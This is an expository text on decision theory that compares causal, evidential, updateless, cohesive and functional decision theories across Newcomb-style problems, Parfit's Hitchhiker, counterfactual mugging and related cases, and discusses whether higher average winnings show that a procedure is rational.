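The expression do(a) means that she sets her act to a without changing her probabilities for hidden facts, such as what the predictor forecast. If s stands for those facts, the CDT probability is the sum over every s of:

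P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

EDT by next act uses P(s | h, a) in place of P(s | h), because the act is evidence about s.

How much the agent would pay to avoid looking depends on which version of EDT she uses. If she evaluates whole plans, she takes into account that she would choose both boxes after looking. This makes the box 99% likely to be empty, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. If she evaluates only her next act, she considers only what the act of looking indicates about the box, which may be nothing. If she thinks the box is 50% likely to be full, looking is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, and she would pay only up to $489,000 to avoid it.

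CDT has only one extension of this kind. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the acts in a plan gives the next observation the same probability as intervening on the next act alone, because later interventions provide no evidence about earlier events.

This affects the buyer who can opt out on Monday. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument, on Monday she treats Tuesday's purchase as an onlooker would, as evidence that the box she buys is probably empty. Under the CDT formula of Everitt and colleagues, she treats the purchase as an intervention even on Monday, so she correctly predicts that she will buy but ignores the evidence this gives her about the boxes. She therefore values Tuesday's offer at 50 cents or more and refuses to pay 20 cents to avoid it. She escapes the certain loss but then buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

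The formula also makes the timing of payments matter. Once an act is part of the history, it counts as evidence about the prediction, even if the agent only imagines having done it. If Newcomb's boxes pay out immediately, she takes both. If they pay out one step later, the formula values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so she takes one. No causal decision theorist would want a delay to have this effect. To avoid it, the agent must use her present probabilities for the prediction to value a sequence, and her later probabilities only to forecast what she will do. The calculation for Newcomb Insurance did this by holding p fixed when valuing the boxes, while forecasting the bet from what she would believe after choosing them.

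## How does an updateless agent choose?

A follower of EDT may pay not to look into a box, and a sophisticated buyer who follows CDT may pay to avoid an offer, because both expect their later selves to choose in a way that costs them money. An updateless agent avoids this problem because she ranks whole plans by the beliefs she had before she got her present evidence, instead of ranking her acts again each time she learns something. She then does what the best plan prescribes for the evidence she now has.

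### The procedure

1. List the plans. Each plan f assigns one act to every observation she might make.
2. Score each plan by its expected utility, using her earlier beliefs.
3. Pick the plan with the highest score, f*.
4. Look up the act that f* assigns to what she has actually observed, and do it.

If w₁ to wₙ are the complete courses that events might take, the score of a plan is:

EU(f) = P(w₁ if f) × U(w₁) + … + P(wₙ if f) × U(wₙ)

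Here P(w if f) is how likely w would be, by her earlier beliefs, if she followed f. Updateless theories disagree about what this "if" means, much as CDT and EDT disagree about what it means for single acts. Her observation x matters only in the last step, when she does f*(x). As McAllister (2011) notes in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, she could do the whole calculation before observing anything and consult the result afterwards.

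An updateless agent still responds to evidence. Suppose someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards her for accuracy. The best plan is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball is red. An agent who updated her beliefs after each draw would state the same probabilities.

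The two methods agree when her response to an observation affects only what happens in situations where she makes that observation. A predictor can break this condition, because what she would do after one observation may then affect whether she makes that observation at all, or what she receives after a different one.

### Dai's two versions

The urn example comes from *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. The post's proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

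Wei Dai describes an artificial agent whose decision procedure is a program that takes the agent's memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program at one or more points. A predictor who simulates the agent also runs the agent's program, so the agent's output for a given input affects the prediction and anything else in the world that depends on that output.

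In the 2009 version, the agent considers how the world would turn out if its program returned each possible output for the input it actually received. It returns the output with the highest expected utility, without first discarding the possibilities that its input rules out. Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that estimates these consequences, but does not specify how it would work.

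This version scores outputs one input at a time, and *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (Dai, 2010) describes a case where that fails. Someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must answer A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing otherwise.

To score the answer A, copy 1 needs to know what copy 2 would say if copy 1 said A. Suppose copy 1 saying A implies that copy 2 also says A. By symmetry, B implies B, so copy 1 expects $0 from either answer. Suppose instead that copy 1 saying A implies that copy 2 says B. By symmetry, B then implies A, so both answers look worth $10 and copy 1 may as well say A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also says A, so they get nothing.

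The corrected version, which Dai calls UDT1.1, scores whole plans.

| Number 1 answers | Number 2 answers | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two plans tie for best. The copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, and each then looks up the answer for its own number in the chosen plan.

The 2009 version can also fail when there is no tie. Suppose an agent sees how a coin has landed and then asks for $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If it scores each answer separately and expects that it would have asked for $10 after the other result, it asks for $10. If it compares plans that cover both results, it asks for $20 however the coin lands.

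We could make the 2009 version work by having copy 1 assume that copy 2 will say B, and copy 2 assume that copy 1 will say A. Each would then answer correctly, but only because we chose its assumptions to produce that result.

The correction works because the copies share a program and preferences. One reader of Dai's post asked what would happen if two agents had different programs and their labels were a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2. Neither agent could count on the other to order the labels the same way, so they might break the tie differently. Dai offers no solution for agents with different programs and preferences.

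### Parfit's Hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described a case in which an agent needs a stranger's trust, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adds numbers to it. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. For her, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

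Once she is in the city, a follower of CDT refuses to pay, because paying would cause her to lose $1,000 and gain nothing. A follower of EDT also refuses. She already knows that she is safe, so learning that she will pay would just be bad news. Both can foresee in the desert that they will refuse, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there.

An updateless agent compares a plan to pay after reaching the city with a plan to refuse. If the driver predicts both plans with equal accuracy, the plans have the following values.

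Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She therefore pays. This is correct by the average payoff of the procedure but incorrect by the standard of actual payoff, because she has already been rescued and would keep the $1,000 if she refused.

### Transparent Newcomb

In this variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor's rule for putting in the million varies between versions, and the best plan depends on the rule. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, he puts it in if and only if he predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw both boxes full. He ignores what she would do if she saw that the million was missing.

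A follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever she sees. So does a follower of EDT, because she already knows what the boxes contain and her choice gives no further evidence about that. If the predictor is 99% accurate, they average $11,000. An updateless agent compares four plans, where "one" means taking only the box meant for the million.

| If the million is there | If it is missing | Expected payoff |
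|---|---|---|
| One | One | $990,000 |
| One | Both | $990,010 |
| Both | One | $10,010 |
| Both | Both | $11,000 |

The best plan is to take one box if the million is there and both if it is missing. This plan earns $1,000,000 when the predictor is right and $1,000 when he is wrong, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An updateless agent follows this plan, so an agent who sees the million takes it and leaves the $1,000.

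In other versions, the predictor puts in the million if and only if he predicts that she will actually take one box. For some agents, this rule does not allow exactly one correct prediction. If she would take one box only when the million is missing, either prediction will be false, and if she would do so only when the million is there, either will be true.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case of this type from Gibbard and Harper. He excludes agents who would make every prediction false, and assumes that the predictor leaves out the million when either prediction would come true. Under these assumptions, the plan that was worth $990,010 earns only $1,000, and the best plan is to take one box whatever the agent sees. If the predictor made a rare error and left that box empty, an agent following this plan would still leave the $1,000 and get nothing.

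Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, in Drescher's version, the problem has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker. Someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if he predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the two descriptions draw attention to different things, the money left in the box in one case and dying in the desert in the other. Or people may feel that refusing to pay would betray someone who saved their life. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees the agent $1,000 more. (Whether one-boxers' higher winnings count against this is a question for the next section.)

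In the usual Newcomb's problem, updateless choice also removes an EDT follower's reason to pay to avoid looking in the opaque box. An updateless agent expects to leave the $1,000 even if she sees the million, so looking does her no harm if the predictor is equally accurate whether or not she looks.

### Counterfactual Mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced this problem in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicted that she would have paid him $100 if it had landed tails. The coin has landed tails, so he explains these rules and asks her for the $100.

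By CDT she should refuse, because paying costs $100 and causes nothing good. By EDT she should refuse as well. Paying would be evidence that she would have received $10,000 on heads, but she knows that the coin landed tails. An updateless agent scores the plans from before the toss. If the predictor is always right, the values are:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

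She therefore pays. The predictor doesn't have to be infallible. If he is right with probability r about both payers and refusers, paying has an expected value of $5,000r − $50 and refusing has an expected value of $5,000 × (1 − r), so paying is better when r is above 50.5%.

In the other two cases, an agent who follows the best plan has usually received something worth a million dollars by the time she gives up $1,000. Here, the agent who pays has received nothing and knows she never will. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes her reasoning in terms of two worlds, one with heads and one with tails. Her decision affects both, and she gives them equal weight even after learning which one she is in. This explains how the theory reaches its answer, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks she should now care only about the world she is in.

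Followers of CDT and EDT would also commit themselves to paying if they could do so before the predictor examines them. After he has made his prediction but before they learn how the coin landed, a follower of EDT would still commit, because paying is evidence of a favorable prediction. A follower of CDT wouldn't, because she can no longer influence the prediction. Once they know the coin landed tails, neither would commit.

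A follower of CDT can end up paying if the predictor works by simulating her, because she may suspect that she is the simulation. If she is, agreeing to pay would help cause the real agent to receive $10,000. That possibility gives her an ordinary causal reason to agree if she cares about the real agent's money.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham arrives at a similar procedure through a dispute about binding, which began with a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one after another, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10.

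Taking any one piece doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many others, so she is always better off taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had almost 1 by taking only the first hundred pieces.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't blame standard decision theory for this result, because Eve would avoid it if she could bind herself. Meacham replies that this only tells us she would do well in some other situation. He also shows that a decision rule can avoid the disaster without giving her any new powers. Under cohesive decision theory, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, had she been able to. She scores each comprehensive strategy s, which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face:

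Score of s = ic(w₁ : s) × iu(w₁) + … + ic(wₙ : s) × iu(wₙ)

Here ic stands for her initial probabilities and iu for her initial utilities. She then follows the highest-scoring strategy in her present problem. Eve has no best strategy, since taking one more piece before stopping is always slightly better. Meacham therefore allows her any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit, such as stopping after a large number of pieces.

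Like the corrected version of Dai's theory, cohesive decision theory uses the agent's earlier beliefs to compare whole plans. It also avoids the defect in Dai's 2009 version. Copies with different numbers have different beliefs and therefore face different decision problems, so a single strategy can give them different answers.

The theories differ over what it means to suppose that the agent follows a plan. Dai asks what would follow logically if a program returned certain outputs. The colon in Meacham's formula can be read causally or evidentially, so his theory has two versions. They give different answers to a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born. Meacham points out that a follower of CDT would take both boxes here even if she could bind herself in advance, because nothing she did could influence the forecast. Under the causal version of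 his theory, the agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, which is to take both boxes. Under the evidential version and Dai's theory, she should take one.

Some people object to Meacham that an agent should act on what seems reasonable by her present beliefs, not her initial ones. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory recommends. He also notes that her present beliefs do matter, because they help to determine which decision problem she looks up. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory ignores evidence. It doesn't explain why initial beliefs should be the ones that rank the strategies, and Meacham defends that choice by the verdicts it leads to. (What counts as "initial" is also disputed, and a later section takes this up.)

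### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both show 7336, although neither influences the other. In their terms, two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. When an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) imagines her function returning a different output, she also imagines a change in everything that subjunctively depends on it, including the predictor's forecast. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

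An updateless agent disregards some correlations between her choice and other facts. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. The lesion doesn't compute her decision function, so she assumes her choice makes no difference to whether she has it. If she enjoys smoking, she smokes, as a follower of CDT would.

With V for the utility she will receive and x for what she has observed, the two theories rank acts as follows.

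CDT value of a: the expectation of V given do(act = a) and x

FDT value of a: the expectation of V given do(output of her function for x = a)

The formulas differ in two ways. In FDT, the agent intervenes on the output of a function instead of on a physical act. She also uses x only to identify which output to intervene on, and no longer as evidence about the world.

Suppose an FDT agent sees the million in Drescher's version of Transparent Newcomb. She considers what her function might return for that observation. Let q be her probability that the function would return "both boxes" if the million were missing.

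One box: $990,000 + $10q

Both boxes: $10,010 + $990q

Taking one box is better whatever q is. This calculation is strange because she can see the million while she does it, yet when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which it is probably missing.

This formula resembles Dai's 2009 version because it scores acts for one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a formulation that compares whole plans, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

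FDT's developers acknowledge another difficulty. Logic determines what a function returns, so supposing that it returns something else is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. They have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions. Their formula requires a graph showing what depends on the function, and they say that how to find this graph is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Dai's "mathematical intuition" leaves much the same problem unsolved.

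### Two ideas within FDT

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that FDT combines two separate ideas. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event, with arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph gives each event a second node for the mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. For the agent's act, the mechanism is her decision rule, which in these one-choice problems is the same as a plan. The graph for Transparent Newcomb looks like this, leaving out the mechanism for the payoff:

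```
decision rule --------> forecasting rule
      |                        |
      v                        v
     act <- - - - - - - - prediction
      |                        |
      +-------> payoff <-------+
```

The dashed arrow means the agent sees the result of the prediction before she acts. Without it, the graph represents the usual version of Newcomb's problem.

A follower of CDT intervenes on her act, which cuts its links with its causes, so she treats the prediction as fixed. An updateless agent instead intervenes on her decision rule, which affects the payoff through both her act and the prediction. She also does not update on what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues stress that she must make both changes. If she compared rules but took it as given that the million was there, no rule could change the probability of that, and she would take both boxes.

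The other idea in FDT is a logical notion of causation, under which changing an agent's rule means changing what her program does wherever it runs. Under a physical notion, it means changing only the physical result of loading the program into her. In a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who run identical programs, the logical change also affects the agent's twin, while the physical change does not. An agent following FDT therefore stays silent and expects her twin to do the same.

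MacDermott and colleagues combine the two ideas in different ways to get six theories. They call a theory "updateful" if the agent chooses an act based on what she has observed.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Identical prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Stay silent |
| CDT | Both | Both | Confess |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both | Stay silent |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |
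| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Confess |
| FDT | One box | One box | Stay silent |

In Transparent Newcomb, all the updateless theories favor taking one box when the million is there, whichever notion of causation they use. Prisoners who follow FDT act differently from those who follow updateless CDT because FDT uses logical causation.

An agent who follows updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because, in the causal graph, her decision rule is a cause of the prediction. That assumption is reasonable if the predictor examined her. It is harder to accept if he made the prediction before she was born, since a rule she acquired later can't have caused it. For the same reason, the causal version of Meacham's theory recommends taking both boxes in that case.

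The graph also shows why the predictor's instructions need careful wording. If the prediction depends on the agent's act, the act depends on what she sees, and what she sees depends on the prediction, the arrows form a circle. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on her decision rule, for example by having the predictor forecast what she would do if she saw the million.

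They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it rarely leads to different choices and doesn't require a theory of logical causation. It can lead to different choices from ordinary EDT, as in a blackmail case due to Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A woman hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. By EDT she should pay once the letter arrives, because paying would prove that she has no termites. But planning to pay doesn't make termites less likely, and it costs her $1,000 whenever she has none, so an updateless agent refuses.

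### How updateless choice differs from resolute choice

A resolute agent who promised in the desert to pay will pay in the city, and so will an updateless agent. Both follow a plan that looked best earlier, even if another act now looks better. The resolute agent follows the plan because she adopted it, whereas an updateless agent may follow it without ever having adopted one.

Suppose an agent first hears of Counterfactual Mugging when the predictor tells her that the coin has landed tails. A resolute agent has made no plan for this, so resoluteness gives her no reason to pay. An updateless agent works out which plan would have been best by her earlier beliefs and follows it, so she pays. Meacham emphasizes that cohesive decision theory requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, unlike the proposals of McClennen and of the philosophers Michael Bratman and David Gauthier.

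The two also differ when an agent has adopted a bad plan. If she miscalculated in the desert and resolved not to pay, resoluteness favors refusing. An updateless agent who notices the error in the city will pay, because she gives no special weight to the plan she actually made.

An updateless agent also doesn't have to plan from beliefs she held at a moment of choice. It therefore doesn't matter when she first had something to decide, and she avoids Oesterheld and Conitzer's objection about the peppermint.

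*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping the recommendations of such theories but explaining them as something like "cooperating with your past self" rather than as part of decision theory. This brings updateless choice closer to resolute choice. The explanation fits the hitchhiker well, since in the desert she wanted to be someone who would pay. It fits less well when the agent had never heard of the predictor, because her past self had no wishes about him. She would have to act as her past self would have wanted if she had considered the matter.

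When an updateless agent's desires change, its choice depends on whether it evaluates plans by its initial desires or its present ones. Under cohesive decision theory, Hammond's potential addict should try the drug and then stop, as a resolute agent would, if he uses his initial utilities. But Meacham also describes a variant that keeps the earlier probabilities and uses the agent's present utilities. Suppose the man ranks continuing above everything else once he has tried the drug. Under this variant, he tries the drug because of his initial desires, continues because of his new ones, and ends up addicted, like the naive agent.

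## Does earning more show that a procedure is rational?

An updateless agent leaves $1,000 behind in Transparent Newcomb and pays the driver once she is safe in the city. The main argument for choosing this way is that agents who do so are better off on average. One-boxers have long used a similar argument against causal decision theorists, usually as a taunt: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Correctness here means a procedure's average payoff, and the dispute is over whether a procedure that does well by this standard is also rational.

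### The argument from winnings

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, gives the argument two premises:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT are richer, on average, than agents who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that following EDT is rational in this problem and following CDT is not.

A simpler version of the argument is that one-boxing has a higher expected return than two-boxing ($900,000 against $101,000 if the predictor is 90% accurate), and rational agents maximize expected return. But an act's expected return, in this sense, is its EDT value, so the second premise is the very claim that causal decision theorists deny.

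Both sides agree that one-boxers are richer but disagree about why. Gibbard and Harper argued that if someone predicts behavior well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis agreed, writing that two-boxers aren't rich because "riches were reserved for the irrational" (quoted in Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024, *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*).

Meacham finds this reply consistent but unsatisfying. It gives a one-boxer no reason to change her mind, because she thinks an act with a predictable reward is the rational one. Some people read the reply as saying that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, considers that claim false but doesn't think Gibbard, Harper or Lewis made it. On his reading, they say only that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, which they consider irrational.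 The predictor would give the million just as readily to someone who took one box for excellent reasons.

James Joyce gives two-boxers a question of their own. He imagines Rachel, who took both boxes and has $1,000, and Irene, who took one and has a million. Rachel asks Irene why she left the other $1,000 behind. If Irene responds by asking why Rachel isn't rich, she has changed the subject. Rachel already knows why she isn't rich: her opaque box was empty. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think neither question can persuade the other side, since each presupposes a standard of rationality that the other side rejects. On their view, someone who misses out on money in this way may look absurd without being irrational. Their description of this exchange is fair, but there may be other problems in which both sides would accept winnings as evidence.

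### Success-first decision theory

Gibbard and Harper described a version of Transparent Newcomb in which followers of EDT and CDT both usually leave with $1,000, while someone who would take only one box whatever she saw usually gets $1 million. They considered her policy crazy and concluded that winnings are a poor guide to rationality.

Greene accepts the facts but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks one-boxers' winnings give us a reason to look for a theory whose followers do well in both Newcomb's problem and Transparent Newcomb. He calls such a theory "success-first". He doesn't think the winnings vindicate EDT, because in Transparent Newcomb a follower of some third theory could direct the same taunt at followers of both EDT and CDT.

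Greene compares decision theory to a drug trial, in which a researcher varies the treatment and observes how patients do. A decision theorist can run a similar trial as a thought experiment, but she must choose what to vary. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than people who take one, whether or not they can see the money. If she varies the decision theory and lets the predictor examine each agent, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing get far more. Greene therefore thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what to vary, and needn't disagree about how to define expected utility.

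Greene varies the theory because he thinks rationality should not be a handicap. If we hold people's goals fixed and remove all differences in ability, belief and luck, it would be odd for the rational people to do worse than the others. In *Rationality and Success* (2013), he had already argued that always choosing what is best at the time of decision is a liability for agents whom others can predict.

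He borrows part of his method from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name a side of a coin, and both win a prize if they name the same side. Standard game theory offers no reason to prefer either side, and people who chose at random would win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best available rule is a rational one, however we justify it.

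A two-boxer can accept all this about coins and still object that an agent in front of the boxes chooses an act, not a theory. Greene agrees that two-boxing is the more effective act. He asks only that people who judge rationality by acts admit that rational agents sometimes end up poorer.

Greene's test starts when an agent could first adopt a theory, so if the predictor made his forecast before she was born, her theory had no effect on it. Greene says that we would then be testing whatever produced the agent, not how rationally she decides. Many one-boxers will find this limit awkward, because they earn more than two-boxers by just as much in this case as in the usual one.

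### Functional decision theory and fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares also judge theories by what their followers would earn on average if they faced a problem repeatedly. They imagine an agent who faces Newcomb's problem and then the case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The agents who do best take one box and smoke, as followers of functional decision theory (FDT) do. Followers of CDT take both boxes and smoke, while followers of EDT take one box and, unless the tickle defence works, don't smoke.

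Causal decision theorists object that one-boxing and refusing to smoke are the same mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would choose to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examined her, but would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't protect her from cancer. So the two problems differ in a way that matters even by CDT's standards.

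Their argument also relies on a wider range of cases. In one, a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running, and publication would hurt her too, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay once it is running, so they are good targets. A follower of FDT refuses, so an accurate blackmailer leaves her alone. Even if the blackmailer mistakenly targeted her 0.09% of the time, refusing would cost her $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she would lose if she were someone who pays.

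However, the result depends on whose payoffs we average. Of all the agents the blackmailer considers, those who would refuse lose the least, but among those who have received a demand, the ones who refuse lose $1,000,000 and the ones who pay lose $1,000. In Transparent Newcomb, people who would leave the $1,000 behind do best overall, but among people who see the million, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. An agent who sees the million knows she is one of these people, which supports Schwarz's verdict that she should take both boxes. A defender of FDT can reply that the agent's procedure helps determine whether she sees the million in the first place. The argument from winnings is stronger in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent doesn't know whether the million is there.

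Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories only on fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. They don't claim that followers of FDT always do best. A predictor could reward people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that this is a good way to decide. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor doesn't care why the agent takes one box. It would be unfair if he scanned her brain and left the box empty because she followed CDT. Greene has a similar condition. We learn nothing about CDT from a demon who kills its followers, just as we learn nothing about a flu drug from a trial in which someone poisons the patients who receive it.

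Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness.

### Did the winners have better opportunities?

Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in a different way. He compares it to a case in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for anyone he judges to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people usually take one box and everyone else usually takes both, one-boxers end up much richer. Their eye color explains their wealth, and each of them would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are again richer because they have better opportunities.

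Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody chooses her eye color, whereas anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Wells can reply that by the time an agent chooses, she can no more control the result of the scan than her eye color. The two sides again disagree about whether an agent's decision procedure is part of what we are judging or part of her circumstances.

To avoid this disagreement, we need a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities. Frank Arntzenius proposed one about baseball. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether her bet will win. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor says, because a winning bet on them pays more than a winning bet on the Yankees, and a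 losing bet costs less. She loses 70 cents a game on average, while someone who always bets on the Yankees gains 70 cents.

Meacham accepts this as a case in which followers of CDT do better, but Wells doesn't. Among people who have learned that they will win their bet, those who bet on the Red Sox get $2 and those who bet on the Yankees get $1. A follower of CDT also won't always bet on the Yankees. If she has learned that she will lose her bet, becoming surer that she will bet on the Yankees should make her surer that the Yankees will lose.

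Wells's own problem works better. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if the coin lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay and then sets a light.

| | He predicted she would take it for free | He predicted she would pay |
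|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on | He tosses a coin |
| Invoice in the box | He tosses a coin | Light off |

The agent can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose she follows EDT and thinks the predictor is infallible. If she looks, she will value the acts as follows.

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667 |
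| Light off | 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If she looks, she will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. But before she looks, the box is equally likely to hold the check or the invoice whichever act she expects to choose, so paying for it is worth −$2,000 and taking it for free is worth $1,000. She spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, which leaves her with −$1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that both agents' choices stay the same if the predictor is only 99% accurate.

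The predictor doesn't influence what is in the box, so followers of EDT can't blame their losses on worse opportunities. They also can't reply that they still end up richer than followers of CDT, as they can when they pay not to look in Newcomb's problem. Wells concludes that EDT is false.

However, the case doesn't count against updateless choice. An updateless agent plans to take the box for free whatever the light shows, so she has no reason to avoid looking, and she also gains $1,000 on average.

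Followers of CDT don't always do better when opportunities are equal, either. In Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus, the traveller can pay $1 to let a truly random coin choose his city. Death foresees everything except the coin. Travellers who pay survive half the time, and the others die, although each of them could have survived by going to the other city. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of CDT won't pay. By CDT, the better-looking city always offers at least a 50% chance of survival, so the coin isn't worth a dollar. Greene suggests that CDT might be defended on the grounds that a traveller who is indifferent between the cities must break the tie somehow, and by CDT he should pay for a method that Death can't foresee.

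### Two professors

Adam Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) makes followers of both theories look foolish. In the play, Professor Causey works in a building with electrical outlets that scan the brain of anyone who approaches and predict whether she will touch them.

| | It predicted a touch | It predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the outlet | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
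| Leave it alone | Worse shock | Nothing |

Touching an outlet is better in both columns, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time. Nobody has ever heard the melody. Visitors who leave the outlets alone are fine, and the cats learn to avoid them.

Professor Evidentia can fire a stun gun at a visitor called Neutra, which would give her one shock. Evidentia wants Neutra to have as few shocks as possible. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire today. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra 20 shocks. Otherwise it gave her none. Evidentia doesn't know which happened, but she reasons that Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total if she fires and 20 if she doesn't, so she aims the gun. Neutra remembers last week and begs her not to fire. When Neutra tries to say what happened, Evidentia covers her own ears. Either answer would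 persuade Evidentia not to fire, because firing could then only add a shock, and she thinks that not firing would mean Neutra had already had 20.

Neutra considers both professors irrational. The professors point out that their situations have the same structure, so a rule that requires Causey to leave the outlets alone also requires Evidentia to fire. Elga agrees, and thinks that at least one of our reactions to the two cases must be mistaken, for example because readers may keep suspecting that Causey's outlets are ordinary ones. He concludes that defenders of either theory need to explain why the opposing intuition is tempting, as well as argue for their own view.

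Updateless choice has this difficulty too. An updateless Evidentia would have no reason to cover her ears, because she would plan to fire whatever she heard. But she would then shock Neutra even after learning that Neutra received no shocks last week, which may be harder to accept than refusing to listen.

### Satan's Apple and the binding defence

Satan's Apple involves no predictor. Eve accepts every piece and loses her place in Eden, while someone who stopped after a hundred pieces would do much better. Followers of EDT lose as well as followers of CDT, provided that they don't treat their choice about one piece as evidence about the others.

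Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself. Meacham generalises their defence into the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The three confirmed that this was what they meant. To bind herself in this sense, Eve needs extra options that let her pick a whole plan and go straight to its outcome. Willpower wouldn't help, because a strong-willed follower of CDT would still make only the choices CDT supports.

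The principle protects EDT from the argument from winnings, but not CDT. A follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to one-boxing before she saw the transparent boxes, so her losses there would no longer count against EDT. Binding doesn't help a follower of CDT, however, if the predictor made his forecast before she was born.

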